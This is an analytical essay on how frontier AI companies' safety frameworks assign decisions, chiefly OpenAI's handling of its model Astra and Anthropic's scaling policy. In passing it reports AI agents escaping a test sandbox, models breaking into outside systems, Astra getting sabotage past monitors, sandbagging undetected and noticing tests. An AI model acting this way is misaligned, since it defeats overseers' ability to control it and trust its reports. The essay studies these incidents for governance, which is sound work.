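The two-week pause probably had little to do with the Critical rule. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI presented the pause as part of a response to both the breach and the early evidence about Astra. In another post two weeks later, it tied the pause to the breach alone. Neither post gives a start date, but if the pause began soon after the discovery on 19 and 20 July, it was over, or nearly over, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra.

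The hold on the largest run may have been the biggest sacrifice, but that run was for later versions of Astra, so the hold did not directly delay the model that OpenAI released in September. The second pause and the work on safeguards delayed that model.

OpenAI had begun to slow down before it announced anything about Astra. At the Black Hat security conference that week, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

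### Whether a partial pause met the rule

Version 2's table of thresholds includes an instruction to "halt further development" until Critical-level safeguards are specified. The main text is milder, requiring sufficient safeguards during development. OpenAI's summary announcing version 2 in 2025 mentioned only the milder requirement.

The two requirements fit together as a sequence in which the company stops, writes the standards, and then continues under them. But in August 2026, OpenAI continued some of the work while it was still raising its standards. On 7 August it listed measures intended to ensure that "further development of this model happens safely and securely". By 18 August, only some of Astra's training and evaluations met the new requirements. Axios described the slowdown as required by the framework, which is true of the milder requirement, but the table calls for a halt.

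OpenAI could argue in its defence that Astra was not yet Critical. On 6 August, OpenAI had only failed to rule out that level, and for a model merely forecast to reach it, the framework requires extra safeguards but does not mention halting. This defence fits the framework's wording better than it fits OpenAI's practice of treating a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out. It would be odd if that practice triggered every consequence of the threshold except halting, which is the most important.

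A better defence is that a complete halt would have been a mistake. Training a model to respect security restrictions is development, and testing it is hard to separate from development. Stopping everything would have left OpenAI with a dangerous model that it could neither improve nor properly test. But version 2 contains no exception for safety work, and OpenAI did not limit the continued work to safety. A halt with a narrow, written exception for safety work would have avoided this problem and left less to the judgment of people who wanted to finish the model.

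OpenAI's remaining defence is that the Critical standards already existed, in which case the framework did not require a halt at all.

### Whether the standards existed in writing

The published framework did not specify safeguards for Critical models. Its example safeguards and mandatory security controls are all for High models. In 2025, the online review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already described the responses to Critical capability as "not yet specified".

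OpenAI may already have had an internal standard on 7 August. Staff paused the activities that fell short of the strengthened requirements that day, so someone must already have decided what the requirements were. Engineers had also been tightening security since the breach, so some of this work predated the finding about Astra. But OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, and on 1 September that it had held back the larger runs while it "established higher bars". Both phrases suggest that it was still writing the standard during August.

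A passage in the 1 September post is the closest thing to a public Critical standard. It sets two aims for safeguards during development and before release. They must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra against well-defended critical systems, and they must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. OpenAI doesn't specify how robust the prevention must be or how quickly the safeguards must detect and contain those actions.

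OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out more concrete conditions for use inside the company. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of the model and monitors every use of Astra with tools. New versions must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, then go through a period of restricted use before becoming widely available as coding agents. Version 2 lacked a gate like the alignment evaluation. But outsiders can't check whether these conditions amount to a Critical standard, because OpenAI hasn't published one.

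On this evidence, OpenAI probably met the milder requirement. It met the stricter one only if it had finished specifying its Critical standards by 7 August, which its own account makes unlikely.

### Why OpenAI decided to rewrite the framework

In its 18 August announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework mainly because of the speed of its own research. It said signals from upcoming models showed the need for a broader approach. It wanted the new version to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, and to account for the environments in which models operate. It also intended to involve outside organisations.

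These reasons match what went wrong. Version 2 builds its reports and reviews mainly around deployments, but the breach happened during a test, and the hardest decisions about Astra that month concerned training.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave reporters another reason for urgency, the need to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A framework that governs only OpenAI's models can do little about that directly, though other companies might copy it.

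The timing is the weak point, because OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model and had committed to reviewing the text for "continued sufficiency" at least once a year. By August 2026, version 2 was sixteen months old. OpenAI may have reviewed it privately and left it unchanged, which the commitment allows. If so, OpenAI either overlooked the lack of any Critical standard or decided that the standard could wait.

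One argument for waiting to write a standard is that nobody in early 2025 could test a safeguard against a model like Astra, so a standard written then might have been badly wrong. The drawback is that people who write a standard after the model is finished know which version would let them release it.

### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it for safety, but did not help with the hacking. In about 41 hours of total work, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack on the current release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

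The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against hardened targets, and one version of the definition requires success against many of them.

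OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra was still only High. It chose the stricter rating instead, which brought extra duties and bad publicity. That choice is some of the better evidence that OpenAI took the threshold seriously.

### The evidence for release

OpenAI had to show that its safeguards would work against malicious users and against Astra itself.

On malicious use, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI also uses separate software to block dangerous answers, and it limited the most advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. Four private companies attacked the combined safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

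To test how the model behaves when acting on its own, staff built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training and to caution that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. That caution is needed because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it, and in a separate simulation of coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested more than three times as often as Sol's.

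OpenAI's second line of defence here is monitoring, and Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI admits that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes got sabotage past them, and it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected. OpenAI points out that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and it could reasonably judge the remaining risk acceptable. Still, it was releasing its most dangerous model to date as one of the main ways of catching misbehaviour was getting weaker, and version 2 does not indicate how much weakening would be too much.

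### Who decided

The public record identifies the decision-makers for only one of the main steps.

| Step | Who decided, according to OpenAI | Who should decide under version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that Critical could not be ruled out, 6 August | Nobody named | The SAG |
| Pausing some Astra work, 7 August | Nobody named | OpenAI Leadership |
| Restarting the large run, 28 August | Nobody named | OpenAI Leadership |
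| Classing Astra as Critical, 1 September | Nobody named | The SAG |
| Judging the safeguards sufficient for release, by 3 September | OpenAI Leadership, after a recommendation from the SAG | OpenAI Leadership, after a recommendation from the SAG |

The last row is based on OpenAI's statement in the system card that an internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's recommendation and leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for the public launch. OpenAI therefore seems to have followed the procedure described in version 2 for the release. The statement doesn't name the person who decided, who could have been Sam Altman or someone he designated.

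It also covers only the launch. For a Critical model, someone must separately judge that the safeguards are sufficient during development, and OpenAI has not said who made that judgment before it restarted the large run. This matters because the run was meant to produce a successor to Astra, presumably a stronger one. OpenAI restarted it four days before announcing that Astra was Critical.

On 7 August, Altman posted that OpenAI was working to make Astra generally available and needed a little longer to do so safely (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*). The post put safety before speed, and it is natural for a chief executive to want to sell a flagship product. But unless Altman delegated the decision, he had announced the outcome he intended weeks before most of the evidence he had to judge existed.

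The SSC's role is harder to establish. OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August, 1 September and 3 September do not mention the committee, and the sentence in the system card names only the SAG and leadership. These documents don't show that the SSC cleared Astra, though it may well have, given Kolter's testimony in May about the committee's final reviews. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, but that describes its general role and doesn't show that the members reviewed Astra, or what they concluded if they did. Paul Christiano was not yet a member, since Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported the appointment on 9 September, six days after the release.

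### Whether the framework worked

OpenAI can fairly claim that its threshold worked as a warning. Staff tested Astra before release, noticed the danger, and told the public within a day. The company then stopped some work, delayed the launch, spent heavily on safeguards, and kept the most dangerous uses from most customers. Without a written threshold, OpenAI could more easily have treated Astra as one more improvement on Sol.

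The framework deserves only part of the credit, because OpenAI had already paused training and started rebuilding its research systems in response to the breach. The Critical finding added the second pause, monitoring of all Astra's tool use, and a more cautious release. If the agents in July had stayed inside their sandbox, OpenAI's security would have been much weaker at the time of the finding. It is hard to say whether a partial pause would have been enough in that case, or whether the launch would have taken only four weeks.

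The charge of reinterpretation is justified for the halt rule. OpenAI replaced a duty to stop with a duty to meet conditions that it was still working out. The milder requirement had been in version 2 from the beginning, but in its posts about Astra, OpenAI cited the need for stronger safeguards and never explained why the instruction to halt did not apply. The replacement was sensible and may even have been safer than a complete stop. It also means that OpenAI Leadership can again decide how much work a halt should cover the next time a model reaches Critical. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to publish the Critical standard and name someone to confirm that a training run meets it before the run starts.

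OpenAI did show that it could hold back a model when it confirmed on 28 September that it would not release a successor called GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe whether a model stayed inside the company or went to users, "but when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar" (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). The remark suggests a lower bar for models that stay inside. That may be right for most of them, but under version 2 a Critical model needs sufficient safeguards even if OpenAI never releases it.

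## Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives "the ultimate determination" to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who runs the policy. Together they decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what the company may develop or deploy based on it. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them.

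### Who approves and who only learns

The policy centers on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers what the company's models can do, the safeguards on them, how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify that risk. In-house experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The CEO and the RSO then approve it. Normally, they only have to send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The Trust is an independent group whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company created it to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders.

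| | Decides or approves | Learns of, or advises on |
|---|---|---|
| CEO | Risk Reports and the plans that follow from them, jointly with the RSO | Internal and outside criticism of each report |
| RSO | The same, plus "relevant" development and deployment decisions and the interpretation of the policy | The same, plus employees' reports of possible violations |
| Board | Changes to the policy, and Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | Other Risk Reports once approved, quarterly updates on reported violations, the choice of outside reviewers |
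| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The choice of outside reviewers, and Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | Other Risk Reports once approved, regular briefings, changes to the policy |

Marginal risk is the danger that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already create. Even if Anthropic thinks AI poses a high risk across the industry, it may argue for going ahead because its own contribution is small. When that argument plays "a major role", the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This lets them veto a decision before it is made, whereas OpenAI's board has to reverse one afterward. But the policy assigns nobody to judge whether the argument's role is major. The CEO and the RSO can also avoid the extra votes by concluding that the absolute risk is low, as Anthropic has so far.

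The Trust gained some of its powers only in April 2026, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). It can now demand an outside review of any Risk Report and reject the reviewers Anthropic proposes. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, it cannot halt a release under the policy. Its greatest power is electing directors. In 2023, Anthropic planned for the Trust to choose a majority of the board within four years. A board chosen that way could replace a reckless CEO, but probably not in time to stop a particular launch.

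The RSO's independence is hard to judge from the policy, which does not specify who appoints the officer or who can remove them. If an employee reports the RSO for a violation, at least one board member must receive the report. The policy has no matching rule for reports about the CEO.

### What starts an assessment

Under the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic used to require a full assessment after a fourfold increase in a model's effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic had extended the interval from three months, partly because the shorter deadline had encouraged rushed work. It admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late.

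The main assessment now happens on a schedule, but two events can require an additional analysis in between. If Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, either from misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) or from automating research.

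For internal use, the second deadline can fall weeks after a model enters use. Suppose Anthropic's engineers start using a new research model on 1 October, and on 20 October staff determine that it is significantly riskier than its predecessors. The analysis is due on 19 November, after seven weeks of use. The policy sets no deadline for the determination itself. The next Risk Report must then discuss how the company decided to deploy the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable, which can improve later decisions but comes too late to affect the original one.

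The RSO might have to approve the model's internal use beforehand, because the officer's duties include approving "relevant" deployment decisions. Anthropic doesn't define "relevant", and no clause requires engineers to wait for approval. Anthropic seems to be more careful in practice, since its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a "pre-internal-deployment review process". Because this process is not in the policy, managers could change it without a board vote, although they would normally have to disclose any noteworthy change to their safeguards in a later report.

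Internal use matters more now that Anthropic doesn't release some of its strongest models. In August it had no plan to release an internal model called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It had finished training two more unreleased models by October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's policy covers unreleased models, but it is clearer about when the company must publish an analysis than about who must agree before staff start working with them.

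Anthropic has no rule for approving dangerous tests. Its policy doesn't mention them, though the RSO could perhaps claim authority over them as development decisions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real outside systems during four hacking evaluations. After these incidents and misbehavior on live websites in other tests, the company restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked (Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026)). Like most of OpenAI's changes, this restriction sets a condition for tests but doesn't name anyone to approve them.

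### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of capability and the protections each would require. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The 2024 rewrite kept this promise, which Anthropic summarised as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

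Under the old rule, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, if a model needed the third level of protection and the company could not provide it immediately, the company could use interim measures that brought the risk down to an acceptable level. Anthropic could also revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But until it did, a CEO who thought the safeguards inadequate was supposed to stop.

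Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed that obligation. For each dangerous capability, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit" to following the second list unilaterally. The gap between the lists is widest for AI that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers. Anthropic thinks a developer of such AI should be able to make a strong argument that even attackers backed by powerful states could not steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, tests of its models' alignment, and public reports, which might not be enough to make that argument.

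A duty to delay remains in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
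- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It must then match their level of safety, and delay until it does.

If instead three companies are close together and one of them is careless, neither duty applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are safe. Commercial pressure to continue would also be strongest in this situation.

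Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that the danger depends on what all developers do together. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, it argues, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid and its own thresholds increasingly hard to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

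The first reason is a sensible objection to pausing alone for years, but a weaker argument for dropping the promise in February 2026, because Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause and added an exception, roughly like the one in OpenAI's framework, for cases where a rival had demonstrably gone ahead without safeguards. Instead, it removed the general duty before any rival had done anything to justify that.

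The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on when making important decisions, and called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He cited a test from Peter Wildeford, under which Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed if the company doesn't meet its own recommendations for the industry even while it is ahead. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, defended both documents as necessary for flexibility, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

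The new policy binds Anthropic to publish Risk Reports, show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees, brief the Trust, and pay for a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, so Zvi goes too far in treating nothing in it as a commitment. But the critics are right about the substance. The old rule required the CEO and the RSO to decide whether the safeguards met a standard and, if they didn't, to stop or reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Now they have to assess the risk, weigh it against the benefits and publish their reasoning, and outside the two situations above, they may decide that a serious risk is worth taking. Version 3.1 clarified that they remain free to pause whenever they think it appropriate.

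### Two decisions to add protection

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone with basic training make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established this. The protections included software to block dangerous answers and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. The policy then in force gave this decision to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

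The old rule worked as intended, because Anthropic treated the doubt left by a test result as a reason to launch the model with stricter safeguards. But eight days earlier, Anthropic had changed its security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders under a state's control. The company argued that the main danger was many users getting around the model's safeguards, which a few employees able to steal the weights would hardly affect. That is plausible for biological weapons, but the timing is awkward because narrowing a standard just before applying it makes it easier to meet.

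The second decision, to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview, went further than any rule required. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 7 April, reported a "striking leap" in its scores on many tests. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic offered it only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The policy has no capability threshold for hacking, only for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

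Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had models of this class from February but held them back from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thought the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. In June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. The one for general use, Fable 5, had extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Amodei describes all this as the company's decision and doesn't identify who made it. The RSO's duties suggest that the officer would have had to approve it, but this is an inference from the rules, not evidence of what happened.

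Amodei can fairly cite the restricted release of Mythos Preview as evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety without being forced to. The restriction also supports his case for flexibility, because it addressed a danger the policy had not singled out. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do under more pressure, because Anthropic had a lead of several months and could wait and still be ahead. The policy also would not have required the board or the Trust to vote on a general release.

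### What METR found in the August Risk Report

METR published two reviews of the August report, on different terms. Three METR staff wrote the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access to data that METR staff now working inside the company have. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR states that the review's conclusions did not change during Anthropic's check before publication.

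These terms were weaker than those Anthropic's policy sets for a full external review, which let reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential. The policy requires a full review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. Anthropic therefore didn't have to invite METR, but it kept a power over publication that it would have to give up in a mandatory review.

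Anthropic argues in the report that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably stop most of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low, up from "very low" in the previous report. Axios reported that Anthropic raised the estimate because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

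METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to how the company trains its models to behave. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Jurkovic and colleagues also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a case disclosed even in the public version, in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

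The reason for a low rating matters to whoever has to approve the next model. If a model is safe because it would not attempt sabotage, or because monitors would catch it, a more capable successor may be safe for the same reason. If it is safe because it lacks the ability, the reassurance weakens with every improvement. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that these abilities could change suddenly as models grow. An approval based on the models of July therefore says little about the two that finished training by October. (Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. That may catch mistakes, but it is a poor check on whether Claude itself is misaligned.)

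The second review, published in November, covered automated research. METR had much more access this time, including extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

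Both the mandatory outside review and the two remaining duties to delay depend on whether Anthropic concludes that a model crosses its threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for AI to have plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress, with further acceleration likely. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, pointed out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

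Anthropic revised this threshold on 8 July, a week before the reference date of METR's review of the July models. The revision clarified that AI tools do not count as crossing the threshold if they only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. That fits the threshold's stated purpose of detecting runaway acceleration. The clarification would do little to keep Anthropic below the threshold if the overall pace of progress has doubled, as METR's later measurements suggest. By October, Anthropic's models were improving at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

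Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His concern is reasonable, and METR was free to publish its overall conclusions.

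Outside criticism can still make Anthropic explain itself better. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and expected the company to update the public text. McCandlish has promised a further report on where Anthropic stands under its own policy. But the company still decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Because the estimate is so close to two, that judgment could determine whether Anthropic has any duty to delay.

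## Who decides at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Anthropic identifies the two officers who approve its risk assessments. Of these four companies, only Meta does the same. Microsoft leaves the decision to "Executive Officers" without giving their titles, and Google DeepMind leaves it to an "appropriate governance function". xAI, now part of SpaceX, explains how it accepts risk but doesn't mention a person or committee.

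All four companies issued a new version of their framework in 2026. Microsoft issued its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with an OpenAI document, in February. Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April, as did Meta with version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. xAI's current framework (2026) took effect on 30 June.

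| | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | First release of a new frontier model, and later versions with material gains | Legal status as a frontier model, or heavy fine-tuning, with repeats at least every six months | A planned deployment, or stronger performance than expected during development | Wider public release and a yearly assessment; optional after updates or incidents |
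| Who advises | Internal and outside experts "as needed" | Staff who write a recommendation | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Legal and compliance reviewers |
| Decision owner | An unidentified "governance function" | Executive Officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The Chief AI Officer, or possibly the Director of Alignment and Risk alone | No person or body named in the rules on accepting risk |
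| Who can reverse the decision | Not stated | Board has oversight, power to reverse not stated | Board has oversight, no power to reverse in the accountability rules | Nobody named in the rules on accepting risk |
| Internal use | Prior approval for high-risk uses, once a model reaches certain levels | Tests begin during training, separate approval not stated | Counts as a deployment, with regular risk assessments | Risk must be acceptable before "use" |
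| Dangerous tests | Approval not stated | Approval not stated | No approver in the governance rules | Controlled sandboxes, no approver in the risk rules |

### Warnings before a threshold

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Each CCL is the minimum capability a model would need to open a path to severe harm. In April the company added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that would be significant but less than severe. It has set two TCLs so far, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for Stealth and Situational Awareness. The second covers models that understand their surroundings and can evade basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

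Staff use early-warning evaluations, which test for capabilities relevant to particular threats, to estimate how close a model is to a CCL. For each CCL, the company sets an alert threshold slightly below it. A model that reaches the alert threshold may not be dangerous yet, but a later version could reach the CCL before staff run the full assessment again. For example, if a CCL corresponded to a score of 100 and models gained up to 15 points between assessments, the alert threshold should be 85 or lower. (These numbers are invented, because the framework contains none.) OpenAI's indicative thresholds come later, since reaching one suggests that a model may already be High.

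After an alert, staff assess how close the model is to the CCL and write a response plan, which usually involves stronger safeguards. If they conclude that the model is still far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable, the plan may change the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable when a test is too easy, because people learn to ignore alerts that harmless models keep triggering. But it also lets a company that wants to launch a model change the threshold that model has just crossed, and the framework does not specify who must agree to the change.

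The alert matters most for AI research. A model reaches Google's first CCL in that field once people have used it to substantially accelerate AI progress, so the company needs an earlier warning to have time to prepare.

Microsoft uses ordinary benchmarks as an early warning. Staff test the model on skills such as reasoning, planning and software engineering during training, after each main phase, and again before deployment. If a model shows frontier capabilities, staff look directly for dangerous abilities and rate each one low, medium, high or critical.

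Reasoning benchmarks give a model little opportunity to break into anything, so Microsoft can use them to learn something about a new model before running a dangerous test. But general ability is an indirect guide to a specific danger. A company could train a model to be much better at hacking without changing its reasoning scores much. Microsoft considers these benchmarks the most useful indicator for now, but plans to replace them with more direct tests as those improve. It has not yet set risk levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation, two of the dangers it tracks.

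Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar ones and uses the new model's performance to decide what to test next. Once a model codes well enough, for example, staff would typically check whether it could assist cyberattacks. xAI relies more on schedules and events. It must investigate a serious incident, but its framework makes retesting the model afterwards optional.

### Who approves a release

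At Google DeepMind, a model that has reached a CCL or TCL can go to outside users only after the governance function finds the residual risk acceptable. For a CCL, the function must also have a safety case. In the framework's one-paragraph governance section, Google says it has clearly defined everyone's responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", but it doesn't list any of them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an online analysis, reasonably called the section thin.

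Google DeepMind has two internal councils that could do this job. According to its *Responsibility & Safety* web page, an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg works with the RSC to guard against extreme risks from powerful future systems. Version 3.1 mentions neither council. One of them may be the governance function, or Google may send a small trial and a worldwide launch to different reviewers, which would explain the word "appropriate". Even then, Google could publish the list of reviewers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It recommended an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

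Microsoft's Executive Officers receive the model's ratings before and after safeguards, together with a recommendation from staff. The recommendation has to show that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh what remains, and that customers can use the model securely. The executives must also satisfy themselves that staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. This gives them a duty to question the evidence, which OpenAI's framework does not spell out for its Leadership. But they can pass the decision to delegates, and Microsoft sets no minimum rank for those. (The joint Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft set up with OpenAI is a separate arrangement.)

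Microsoft's limit of low or medium risk is firmer than OpenAI's current standard of "sufficient" safeguards. However, Microsoft checks it by re-evaluating the model's capabilities with the safeguards on, a method OpenAI dropped in 2025 because refusals can hide what a model can do.

Meta's Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model a risk level before safeguards are applied. Meta's rules on who approves a release are inconsistent. One passage lets either the Chief AI Officer or the director approve a deployment alone, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Neither passage gives the director a stated veto. The Chief AI Officer also supervises the director, so Meta comes close to having one executive decide.

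Employees report possible violations to the same two people and to an internal governance team. They can report anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. But the framework has no separate route for complaints about the Chief AI Officer and does not list the board as a recipient of reports.

xAI's answer is the "risk owner", a person responsible for reducing an identified risk and watching for serious incidents. This addresses the lack of clear risk owners that Stelling and colleagues found at most companies. The passage that creates the role doesn't name the owners, even by job title, and gives them no power to halt anything. xAI may temporarily shut down a system if keeping it running would "materially and unjustifiably" raise a risk, but the provision on shutdowns doesn't mention risk owners. An owner who wanted to stop a system would presumably have to persuade someone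 else.

The boards of Microsoft and Meta have general oversight, and a company's directors can usually overrule its managers. But neither Microsoft's framework nor Meta's rules on accountability require anyone to tell the board about a disputed release. At Anthropic, by contrast, the board and an independent trust must approve some risk reports before they take effect.

### How the process worked for Gemini 4 Argon

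Google introduced its most capable model, Argon, on 30 September 2026. The first outside users were members of its Fairwind Program for governments and trusted partners, and paying customers were to follow, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October.

The report largely follows the order of the framework. For each kind of misuse, it describes the threats, compares the model with the critical capability level (CCL) and covers independent external testing. It then discusses how well the safeguards cover harmful requests and resist jailbreaks, followed by loss of control.

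Google could not rule out that, without safeguards, Argon was "approaching" the CCLs for cyberattacks and biological information, or the TCL for stealth. It added safeguards and a system for monitoring agents, according to Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, which quotes the report at length. The framework requires a response plan for a model that is approaching a CCL and a safety case for one that has *reached* it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both treated a threshold as crossed when they could not rule it out. If Google applied the full process to Argon anyway, it was similarly cautious, but its wording doesn't commit it to doing so with the next model.

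Google also made three broader judgments: how far AI had automated the company's own research, how likely the company was to lose control of its models, and how Argon tends to behave. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI had taken over some parts of the work.

Zvi sees every major lab moving towards overall judgments. He thinks this works if the people in charge respect the spirit of the rules and fails completely if they only want to look safe. He found the labs' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complained that none of them would commit to anything. His concern about relying on judgment applies strongly to Google, which doesn't identify in its framework who makes those judgments.

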